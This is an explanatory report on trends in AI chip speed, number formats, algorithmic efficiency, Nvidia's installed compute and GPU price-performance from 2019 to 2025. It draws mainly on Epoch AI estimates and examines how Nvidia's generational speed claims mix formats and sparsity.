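# Trends in GPU performance, algorithmic efficiency and AI chip production, 2019 to 2025

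## What the three growth rates measure

Forecasters often describe the growth of computing resources for artificial intelligence (AI) with three yearly rates. The usual figures since 2019 are that AI chips become 1.35 to 1.6 times as fast each year, better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third, and the computing power in use grows by a factor of 2.3. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware.

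An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is what AI models mostly require. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s) and depends on its number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists the top speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit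 numbers.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running large amounts of text or other data through it. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody sends it a question. The compute of a training run is its total number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By this approximation, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips don't reach their top speed on real work, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training achieves 40% of it. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about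 26 days.

Forecasters follow these quantities because chip speed and the number of chips determine how many operations a developer can carry out in a month, and the efficiency of the methods determines how good a model those operations yield. Total chip supply also matters, because the largest training runs compete for chips with experiments and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer training runs and better chips.

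### The quoted rates

Peak performance is the highest speed on a chip's specification sheet for a given number format. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI found that peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years among the chips that AI researchers commonly used. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same doubling time for 16-bit numbers. Both rates equal growth of about 1.35 times a year. Over time, developers also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, which chips process faster. Including this shift, performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year.

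Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed result with the methods of a given date. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models predict the next token of standard texts, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months. At that pace, a training run that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP two years later to reach the same score.

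The supply figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the combined computing power of all Nvidia AI chips in service (the installed stock).

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per chip, one fixed format | 1.35 | 2.3 years | 2010–2023 for 32-bit | Epoch AI; Rahman for 16-bit |
| Peak performance per chip, across formats | about 1.6 | 18 months | since 2015 | Epoch AI |
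| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 | 8 months | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |
| Computing power of Nvidia's installed stock | 2.3 | 10 months | 2019–2024 | Epoch AI |

The three growth rates cover different periods. In particular, the threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is an average for 2012 to 2023, so saying that efficiency has tripled every year since 2019 applies that average to a later period.

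The 2.3 measures growth in the total computing power of Nvidia chips, not in their number. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of each Nvidia model by that model's 16-bit speed and added up the results. The figure therefore includes gains in chip speed, and multiplying it by the yearly gain in speed would count that gain twice. Pilz and colleagues separated the two effects for a different group of machines, the world's ten or so most powerful AI supercomputers at any date. The performance of these systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a factor of 1.6 from using more chips and another 1.6 from using faster ones.

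### Yearly factors and doubling times

Some authors give a yearly factor and others a doubling time. They are the same information. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has grown by gᵗ after t years, and it has doubled when gᵗ = 2. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

The formula gives a doubling time of 10 months for g = 2.3, 7.6 months for g = 3, and 27.7 months, or 2.3 years, for g = 1.35. A doubling time of T months converts back to a yearly factor of g = 2^(12/T). The same conversion works for halving times. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, efficiency doubles every eight months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year.

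Growth rates are also commonly given as percentages or in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year. Growth of 36% a year is a factor of 1.36. The number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, so the fivefold growth in training compute is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Small differences in a yearly factor become large ones after a few years. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it halves nine times in six years, a 512-fold gain. Most people round the yearly factor of 2.8 up to 3, which raises the six-year gain to 729-fold. For chips, a yearly factor of 1.35 gives a sixfold improvement over six years, while 1.6 gives a seventeenfold improvement.

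### How to fit a trend

A quantity that grows at a constant rate makes a curve that bends ever more steeply upwards. Its logarithm makes a straight line, because multiplying by the same factor each year adds the same amount to the logarithm each year. So the analyst takes logarithms of the data, finds the line that passes closest to the points (usually by minimising the sum of the squared vertical gaps), and converts the slope back into a yearly factor. The quarterly series behind the 2.3 figure is a convenient example. These are its totals for the last quarter of each year:

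| End of | Nvidia stock, 16-bit FLOP/s | Base-10 logarithm | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 19.74 | |
| 2020 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 20.13 | 2.5 times |
| 2021 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 20.52 | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 20.93 | 2.6 times |
| 2023 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 21.15 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 21.59 | 2.7 times |

The best-fit line through the six logarithms rises by 0.364 a year, and 10^0.364 is 2.3, so six points are enough to recover the published rate. The stock grew by a factor of only 1.7 in 2023 and then 2.7 in 2024, but a straight line fitted to logarithms always gives one constant rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a more elaborate equation, relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and date, but they too assumed that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate.

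### What a confidence interval covers

Published rates usually come with a confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, the method used to calculate a 90% interval would capture the true value nine times in ten. This holds only if the method's assumptions are correct, which is an important condition for these rates.

Epoch AI used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate of Nvidia's stock. It randomly drew 500 new lists of clusters from its list of known computing clusters, recalculated the whole series for each, and measured the spread of the resulting slopes. The median was 2.3, with a 90% interval from 2.2 to 2.5. This interval reflects chance in which clusters were on the original list, but not the analysts' own choices, one of which mattered more. When Epoch AI aggregated its data by year instead of by quarter, the slope fell to 2.1, outside the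 interval.

The effect is much larger for algorithmic efficiency. With their preferred equation, Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. They then pooled the estimates from the ten equations that best predicted data held back from the fit. The median changed little, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. Even setting aside the 256-fold figure, several equations fit the data about equally well but imply quite different rates.

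(Interval widths are not directly comparable between sources either, since the hardware estimates mostly use 90% intervals and Ho and colleagues use 95%.)

### Start dates and samples

The Nvidia series also shows how much a growth rate can depend on the dates chosen. A line through the year-end points from 2019 to 2022 gives growth of 2.5 times a year, and a line through those from 2022 to 2024 gives 2.1. The difference is larger for chip sales, which are measured by the computing power sold per quarter rather than the total stock. Epoch AI found that sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Including 2023 therefore makes the trend look much steeper.

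Starting earlier can also lower the measured growth rate. Pilz and colleagues began their fits in 2019 because they had little data from before then, and they think adding older systems would probably lower the growth they found in the number of chips per supercomputer. They knew of several machines from 2017 and 2018 that performed well above the later trend.

The growth rate also depends on which chips are included. The same authors compared their 1.6 times a year for chips in leading supercomputers with 1.38 times for AI chips in general, both on 16-bit numbers. They suggested that the rates differ because builders of the largest machines buy the best chips available. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years among 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, but every 2.95 years among the fastest GPUs and every 2.07 years among those typical of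 AI research.

Reported growth rates can differ even within one organisation because they measure different things. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that raw operations per second grew around 20% a year, while Rahman reported 36% for 16-bit performance. The lower figure excludes gains from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, the chip units that specialise in multiplying matrices.

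### Who produces the estimates

Every rate in the summary table comes from Epoch AI or from a paper co-written by Epoch AI researchers, and the estimates share data. One important source is Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 AI chips. It includes chips that have been used to train a notable AI model or that a major cloud company rents out for AI work, as well as others clearly designed for AI. The estimate of the stock of Nvidia chips uses the speeds and prices in this database. Pilz and colleagues, a team of four with three members from Epoch AI, used Epoch's hardware data to calculate the performance of the supercomputers on their list. That list became part of Epoch AI's public data, and the Nvidia estimate uses a list of this kind to work out which chips were in service. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's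 AI supercomputer capacity.

Agreement between two figures that rely on the same data is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the 1.6 for chips across formats and the 1.6 for chips in leading supercomputers both depend on Epoch AI's hardware data. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Epoch AI publishes its data and methods in enough detail for others to check them.

Algorithmic efficiency has had more outside scrutiny. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran their own training experiments and concluded in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. Their work isn't entirely independent, though. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues also relied on a growth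 rate for training compute from a 2024 analysis co-written by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, to convert their experimental results into progress over time.

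## Peak speed of a single chip

Chip designers work out peak performance by arithmetic. They multiply the number of arithmetic units on a chip by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, and then by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 108 processor blocks. On 16-bit numbers each block completes 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, a multiply-add counts as two operations, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second:

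108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is the 312 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia (2020) lists for the chip. The A100 also has 6,912 simpler units that each complete one multiply-add on 32-bit numbers per cycle. The same calculation for those units gives 19.5 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's listed speeds for the A100 range from 9.7 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers to 1,248 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

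GPU performance has no single annual growth rate, because each figure on the specification sheet changes at its own rate, and some fall. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) lists a peak speed on 64-bit numbers of 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and only 40 trillion for its successor, the B200. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, reaches 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. That is an eighth of the H100's speed, although Rubin is about nine times as fast as the H100 on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

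### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Shorter formats leave fewer bits for the exponent and mantissa, so they cover a narrower range of sizes or round more coarsely. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only 16 values. The H100 supports two 8-bit formats. One has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits for finer rounding, and the other has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits for a wider range.

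Short formats are faster because a multiplier for short numbers needs fewer transistors, so designers can fit more multipliers on the chip. Short numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

The number in a format's name doesn't always match the number of bits used. Nvidia's TF32, introduced with the A100, uses only 19 bits in calculations (one sign bit, eight exponent bits and ten mantissa bits). Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, averages about 4.5 bits per number because every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. Nvidia reports that models running in NVFP4 often lose less than 1% of their accuracy compared with 8-bit numbers.

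Total Processing Performance summarizes a chip's speed in one figure by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. The H100 has the same figure at 16 bits (990 trillion × 16) and 8 bits (1,980 trillion × 8), so switching to the shorter format doesn't raise it.

### Dense and sparse figures

Since the A100, Nvidia has listed two peak speeds for most formats. The dense figure counts every multiplication. The sparse figure is usually twice as high and applies only if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters in a model are zero, so the chip can skip them. To prepare a model for this, a developer trains it normally, sets half its parameters to zero in the required pattern, and then trains the rest a little more. Nvidia reported almost no loss of accuracy from this method across dozens of models, but only for inference. It described getting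 the same speed-up in training without losing accuracy as "an active research area".

Nvidia often puts the sparse figure first. Its H100 datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with a footnote explaining that the speed without sparsity is half that. Comparing the listed speed with the A100's dense 312 trillion FLOP/s gives a sixfold improvement, but the improvement in dense speed is about threefold. Epoch AI's hardware study used dense figures.

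### Why the estimates are 1.35 and 1.6

The doubling time of 2.3 years comes from Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos's 2023 study for Epoch AI. It covers 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, 45 of them with a known 32-bit speed. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 2.6 years, which means speed grew by a factor of 1.31 to 1.39 a year. They also looked at 1,948 GPUs of all kinds from 2006 to 2021 and found nearly the same growth rate, though the AI chips were faster at any given date. An older estimate, cited in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, put the doubling time for GPUs at 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017.

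32-bit speed has become a poor guide to how useful a chip is for AI. The fastest chip in the study on 32-bit numbers was Nvidia's L40, at about 90 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 reaches only 67 trillion, but it was the fastest in the sample on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which matter more for AI. Too few chips had matrix units to report a growth rate for those formats, so the study compared each chip's speed across formats instead. On average, a chip with matrix units ran 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast on 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast on 4-bit integers.

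These jumps explain the gap between the two yearly rates. Over ten years, growth of 1.35 times a year multiplies speed by 20, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.6 times a year since 2015 multiplies it by 110, which is 5.5 times as much. A single switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units, which multiplies speed by 8 on average, more than covers this difference. Within one format, the same gain would take about seven years at a doubling time of 2.3 years. The extra growth in the 1.6 figure therefore came in a few large steps rather than at a steady yearly rate.

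The growth rate for a fixed number format has also fallen slightly as Epoch AI has added newer chips. A later version of Rahman's 16-bit estimate, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, covers 2008 to 2025 and gives growth of 32% a year (a doubling every 2.5 years), down from 36%.

### Nvidia's main chips, 2016 to 2026

The table lists dense peak speeds for the top chip of each Nvidia generation, in trillions of operations per second. GB200 and GB300 are modules that combine two GPUs with a central processor, so their figures are for one GPU.

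| Chip | Year | Dies | Watts | Transistors (billions) | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 300 | 15 | 10.6 | 21.2 | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 300 | 21 | 15.7 | 125 | 62 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 400 | 54 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 | 80 | 67 | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 1,000 | 208 | – | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
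| GB200 | 2024 | 2 | 1,200 | 208 | – | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2 | 1,400 | 208 | – | – | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | see below | 336 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

(A dash means that the chip doesn't support the format or that the source gives no figure. The 32-bit column is for ordinary arithmetic units. The other columns are for matrix units, except for the P100 and the V100's 8-bit figure. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for integers up to the A100 and for floating-point numbers after it.)

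The Rubin speeds come from Nvidia, which gives no power figure for the chip. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives an unconfirmed figure of roughly 1,800 to 2,300 watts.

How fast did Nvidia's chips improve? The answer depends on the column:

| Measure | From | To | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | 6.3 | 1.36 |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | 12 | 1.28 |
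| 16-bit, matrix units | V100 (2017) | GB200 (2024) | 20 | 1.53 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | V100 (2017) | Rubin (2026) | 32 | 1.47 |
| Fastest format on each chip | V100 (2017) | GB300 (2025) | 120 | 1.82 |
| Fastest format on each chip | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | 1,650 | 2.10 |

The first row almost exactly matches the result of the 2023 study. The 16-bit rows show somewhat faster growth because Nvidia has put more effort into matrix units than into ordinary ones. In the last two rows, the format changes from 16 bits to 4, and peak speed nearly doubles every year.

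Those last rows are also well above Epoch AI's 1.6. Each row compares only two chips, both the best that one company sold, while Epoch AI's database includes chips from many companies. The rows also count a new format as soon as a chip supports it, even if no one uses it yet. The starting chip matters too, because starting with the P100 includes the one-time introduction of matrix units.

### Where the gains come from

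Nvidia (2022) broke down the H100's improvement over the A100 into four factors. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, 1.22 times the A100's 108. Its matrix units do twice as much work per cycle, and its clock is about 1.3 times as fast. It can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which doubles the speed again. Together, these factors make the H100's peak speed about 6.3 times the A100's, or 3.2 times without the change of format.

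Designers used additional transistors to build the extra blocks and the bigger matrix units. The A100 has 54 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) because it is made with a finer manufacturing process. In the 2023 study, the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, while speed doubled every 2.3 years, so designers were also getting more speed from each transistor.

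Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip rather than its speed, and in its usual form predicts that this number will double every two years. From the P100 to the B200, the number of transistors on Nvidia's chips doubled every 2.1 years, but only because the B200 has two dies. The number per die doubled every 2.9 years.

Larger dies helped raise peak speed at first. The P100's die measures 610 square millimetres and the V100's 815. The machines that print the most advanced chips can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, and the A100 and H100 stayed just below that limit, at 826 and 814. To use much more silicon, a designer has to join several dies, as Nvidia did with the B200.

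More silicon running at higher speed also needs more power, and the limit per chip rose from 300 watts for the P100 to 1,400 for the GB300. Nvidia announced three versions of its 2024 design, Blackwell, which show roughly how much speed extra power adds. The B100, B200 and GB200 use the same two-die GPU at 700, 1,000 and 1,200 watts, and their 4-bit speeds are 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 trillion FLOP/s. The GB200 needs 71% more power than the B100 and is 43% faster. Smith couldn't tell from Nvidia's early information whether the GB200 only had a higher clock speed or also had more of its circuits switched on.

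Matrix units produced the largest single jump in peak speed. An ordinary arithmetic unit handles one pair of numbers at a time, and fetching and decoding each instruction takes time and energy. A matrix unit multiplies two small grids of numbers with one instruction, which spreads that overhead across many operations. This suits AI models because most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. The V100, Nvidia's first chip with matrix units, was 1.5 times as fast as the P100 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but 5.9 times as fast on 16-bit numbers (Nvidia, 2017).

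Nvidia kept enlarging its tensor cores. Each processor block completes 512 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle in the V100 and 1,024 in the A100. The figure is 2,048 for the H100's generation and 4,096 for Blackwell, according to slides on Blackwell's design (Tirumala and Wong, 2024).

### How much of Blackwell's gain comes from the second die

On 16-bit numbers, the B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100, but it has two dies instead of one. Each die is only 1.14 times as fast as an H100, so the second die accounts for about 84% of the improvement (measured in logarithms, since the factors multiply). Each die of the GB200, which draws more power, is 1.26 times as fast as an H100, and the second die accounts for about 75% of the improvement.

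Blackwell's processor blocks do twice as much per cycle as the H100's, but each die has fewer of them. A complete Blackwell GPU has 160 blocks, or 80 per die, while the H100's die has room for 144. Those 80 blocks do as much per cycle as 160 of the H100's, which is only 11% more than 144. Nvidia also had no major new manufacturing process for this generation. According to Smith, each die has about 30% more transistors than the H100's, an increase he calls modest by historical standards.

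The B200 is more than two H100s in one package. It is faster than two H100s combined and uses 1,000 watts, compared with their 1,400. The B100 uses the same 700 watts as a single H100 and is 1.8 times as fast. Nvidia also connected the two dies closely enough that software treats them as one GPU. But a customer in 2022 could have doubled their computing power by buying a second H100, so the 2.27-fold increase overstates how much Nvidia had improved speed per unit area of silicon.

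The B200's speed advantage over the H100 rises to 4.5 times when its 4-bit format is compared with the H100's shortest format, which has 8 bits. The second die contributes a factor of 2, the shorter format another factor of 2, and everything else a factor of 1.14.

The next two chips improved mainly on short formats. The GB300 raised dense 4-bit speed by half over the GB200 but left 8-bit speed unchanged. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 on both 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, which matches the growth in transistor count. 8-bit arithmetic runs exactly twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 and B200, but 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Rubin's Total Processing Performance is therefore more than twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia has evidently designed Rubin around short formats, so a trend in 16-bit speed now misses much of what the company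 is trying to improve.

### Huang's law

At Nvidia's 2018 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said that the company's GPUs had become 25 times as fast in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. He called this a new law. *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018) named it Huang's law.

Huang's factor of 25 in five years is about 1.9 times a year. He overstated the growth implied by Moore's law, since doubling every two years gives less than six times in five years. His evidence came from simulations of how molecules move, not from AI. As Perry noted, Huang was also counting progress in memory, connections between chips and algorithms, so peak speeds can't confirm or refute his claim.

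People soon began to apply the law to AI chips, and that version is easier to test. The H100 came out five years after the V100 and is 7.9 times as fast on dense 16-bit numbers. Comparing the H100's dense 8-bit speed with the V100's 16-bit speed gives a factor of 16, and using the H100's sparse 8-bit speed raises it to 32. The GB300 came out five years after the A100 and is 8 times as fast on 8-bit numbers and 12 times as fast on 4-bit numbers. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed gives a factor of 48. In both cases the gain exceeds a factor of 25 only when the newer chip uses shorter numbers than the older one.

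Nvidia's own claims grew. According to The Chip Letter, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that performance on an important class of AI calculations had risen 317-fold since November 2012, which works out at 2.2 times a year. An Nvidia blog post by Merritt, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, defined Huang's law as a yearly doubling of AI performance. In 2023 Dally presented a 1,000-fold gain in inference speed on a single GPU over about a decade. According to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, he was comparing the H100 with the K20X of the early 2010s.

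Dally also explained where the 1,000 came from, which makes this the most useful of the claims. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, lists the four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 |
| Complex instructions, including those for matrix units | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Of the 1,000-fold gain, a factor of 2 therefore depends on using the sparse figure and a factor of 16 on changing formats. Removing both leaves a gain of 31 times. The Chip Letter counts 11 years between the two chips, so this is 1.37 times a year, very close to Epoch AI's rate for a fixed format. Nvidia's claim is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's much lower estimate, although the close match is partly luck, because Dally's figure includes matrix units and Epoch AI's 32-bit trend doesn't.

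The technology journalist Joel Hruska disputed Huang's law in 2020, arguing that it couldn't exist independently of Moore's law, that a few years of data couldn't establish it, and that designers were using up the easy improvements. The Chip Letter, which recounts these objections, replies that the trend has now lasted 11 years and that manufacturing contributed only a small part of it. This answers the second objection better than the first, because finer manufacturing also gave designers the space for larger matrix units. Dally's figure of 2.5 for manufacturing therefore probably understates how much designers relied on it. The Chip Letter largely concedes the third objection and proposes a weaker law, under which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by less and less over time.

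In 2026, Mujtaba reports, Nvidia advertised 40 million times more compute in ten years. This is its largest claim, but it is about data centres and has little bearing on how quickly GPUs improve. Between the P100 and Rubin, the speed of one chip rose 1,650-fold, or about 2,400-fold with Rubin's sparse figure. Even with the higher figure, a further factor of about 17,000 has to come from elsewhere, presumably mostly from putting many more chips into one system.

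### Comparisons that mix formats

Nvidia's claims about the speed of each new generation often compare different number formats, or sparse speeds with dense ones. The table lists five of these claims next to the gain in dense speed for a fixed format.

| Claim | What it compares | Gain at a fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| V100 is 12 times as fast as P100 | 16-bit matrix units with ordinary 32-bit units | 5.9 at 16 bits, 1.5 at 32 bits |
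| A100 is 20 times as fast as V100 | Sparse TF32 with dense 32-bit | 2.5 at 16 bits, 1.25 at 32 bits |
| H100 is 6 times as fast as A100 | 8-bit with 16-bit | 3.2 at 16 bits |
| GB300 is 7.5 times as fast as H100 | 4-bit with 8-bit | 2.5 at 8 bits |
| Rubin is 5 times as fast as Blackwell | Sparse 4-bit with dense 4-bit | 3.5 at 4 bits, 1.6 at 16 bits |

The first claim appears in *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018), a presentation by an Nvidia engineer, which also gives the figure of 1.5 for 32-bit numbers. The last claim compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, which a footnote on Nvidia's own page marks as a sparse figure, with Blackwell's 10,000 trillion, which is dense. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeats the claim without mentioning sparsity. Comparing the sparse figures for both chips gives 2.5 times.

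Some claimed speedups exceed even those in the mixed comparisons. Nvidia advertised the H100 as up to 9 times as fast as the A100 for training large language models and up to 30 times as fast for running them. The H100's peak dense speed is at most 6.3 times the A100's, so the rest must come from other things, such as faster memory and better connections between chips. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, an engineer writing as chuanli11 (2026) expects a rack of Rubin chips to run most existing workloads only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a rack of GB300s.

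A mixed comparison can be valid for a buyer, because a company whose models work as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones does get the extra speed. But forecasters who multiply such claims together can overstate the total gain. The first four claims in the table together imply a 10,800-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300. Even the most flattering comparison, between the P100's 32-bit speed and the GB300's sparse 4-bit speed of 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, gives only about a 1,900-fold gain. Multiplying the claims counts some gains twice, because each claim uses a shorter format or sparsity for the new chip and the next claim often starts from a slower figure for that same chip.

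## Performance per dollar, per watt and on real work

Companies buy AI chips for computation, so the cost per operation matters more to them than the speed or price of a single chip. Suppose a developer pays $30,000 for an H100 and runs it for four years at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Four years is realistic, since Epoch AI found that developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. The chip completes about 5 × 10²² operations in that time, at a cost of about 60 cents per 10¹⁸. At that price, a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses $5.4 million worth of chips.

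Price-performance is peak performance divided by purchase price, usually in FLOP/s per dollar. It excludes the cost of electricity, servers, networks and buildings, and, like speed, it depends on the number format. Nvidia's launch price rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, yet Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Because the H100 costs about six times as much, this implies that it is about 100 times as fast, which is true only if it uses shorter numbers than the P100. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 is 47 times as fast and does about 8 times as much computation per dollar. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is 6.3 times as fast, so performance per dollar hardly changed in six years.

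### The record from 2006 to 2021

The main historical estimates come from *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a 2022 study for Epoch AI by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. They merged two older datasets on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs and divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price.

| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (95% interval) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 1.33 |
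| GPUs common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 1.40 |
| "Top" GPUs | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 1.26 |

The "top" GPUs are those with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, not the fastest ones. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred an estimate that FLOP/s per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. They suspected that the machine-learning GPUs improved faster partly because research labs spent more on good GPUs over time. There were only 26 machine-learning GPUs, and their difference from the whole sample wasn't statistically significant. The 91 GPUs with a known 16-bit speed had a similar doubling time of 2.3 years.

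In the full sample, speed doubled every 2.31 years, only slightly faster than speed per dollar, which implies that prices rose by about 2% a year. But Nvidia's launch prices for its top AI chips rose by about 35% a year between the P100 and the H100. For AI chips, growth in speed per chip is therefore a much poorer guide to what a buyer gains per dollar.

Epoch AI later estimated from its hardware database that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. That is close to the 33% for all GPUs.

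### What the average dollar bought

These older estimates count each chip model once, whether companies bought a thousand or a million of them. In 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for 2023 to 2025 that weights 24 chips by actual purchases. For each quarter it calculates:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

TPPᵢ is the Total Processing Performance of chip i, and unitsᵢ is the number sold in that quarter. The numerator is the total performance companies bought, and the denominator is the total they paid, in constant 2025 dollars.

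Epoch AI's table for the last quarter of 2025 gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying that by spending gives the performance bought:

| Chip | Spending (billion dollars) | Performance per dollar | Performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
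| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

The average performance per dollar is 139.8 / 60.12, or 2.32 times the H100's. The same calculation for the last quarter of 2024 gives 1.29, so a dollar bought 1.8 times as much performance one year later.

A line fitted through all 12 quarters shows performance per dollar rising by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while H100s made up most purchases. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, and by the end of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending. The series covers little more than one change of chip generation, and the fitted rate is sensitive to when that change happened. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year.

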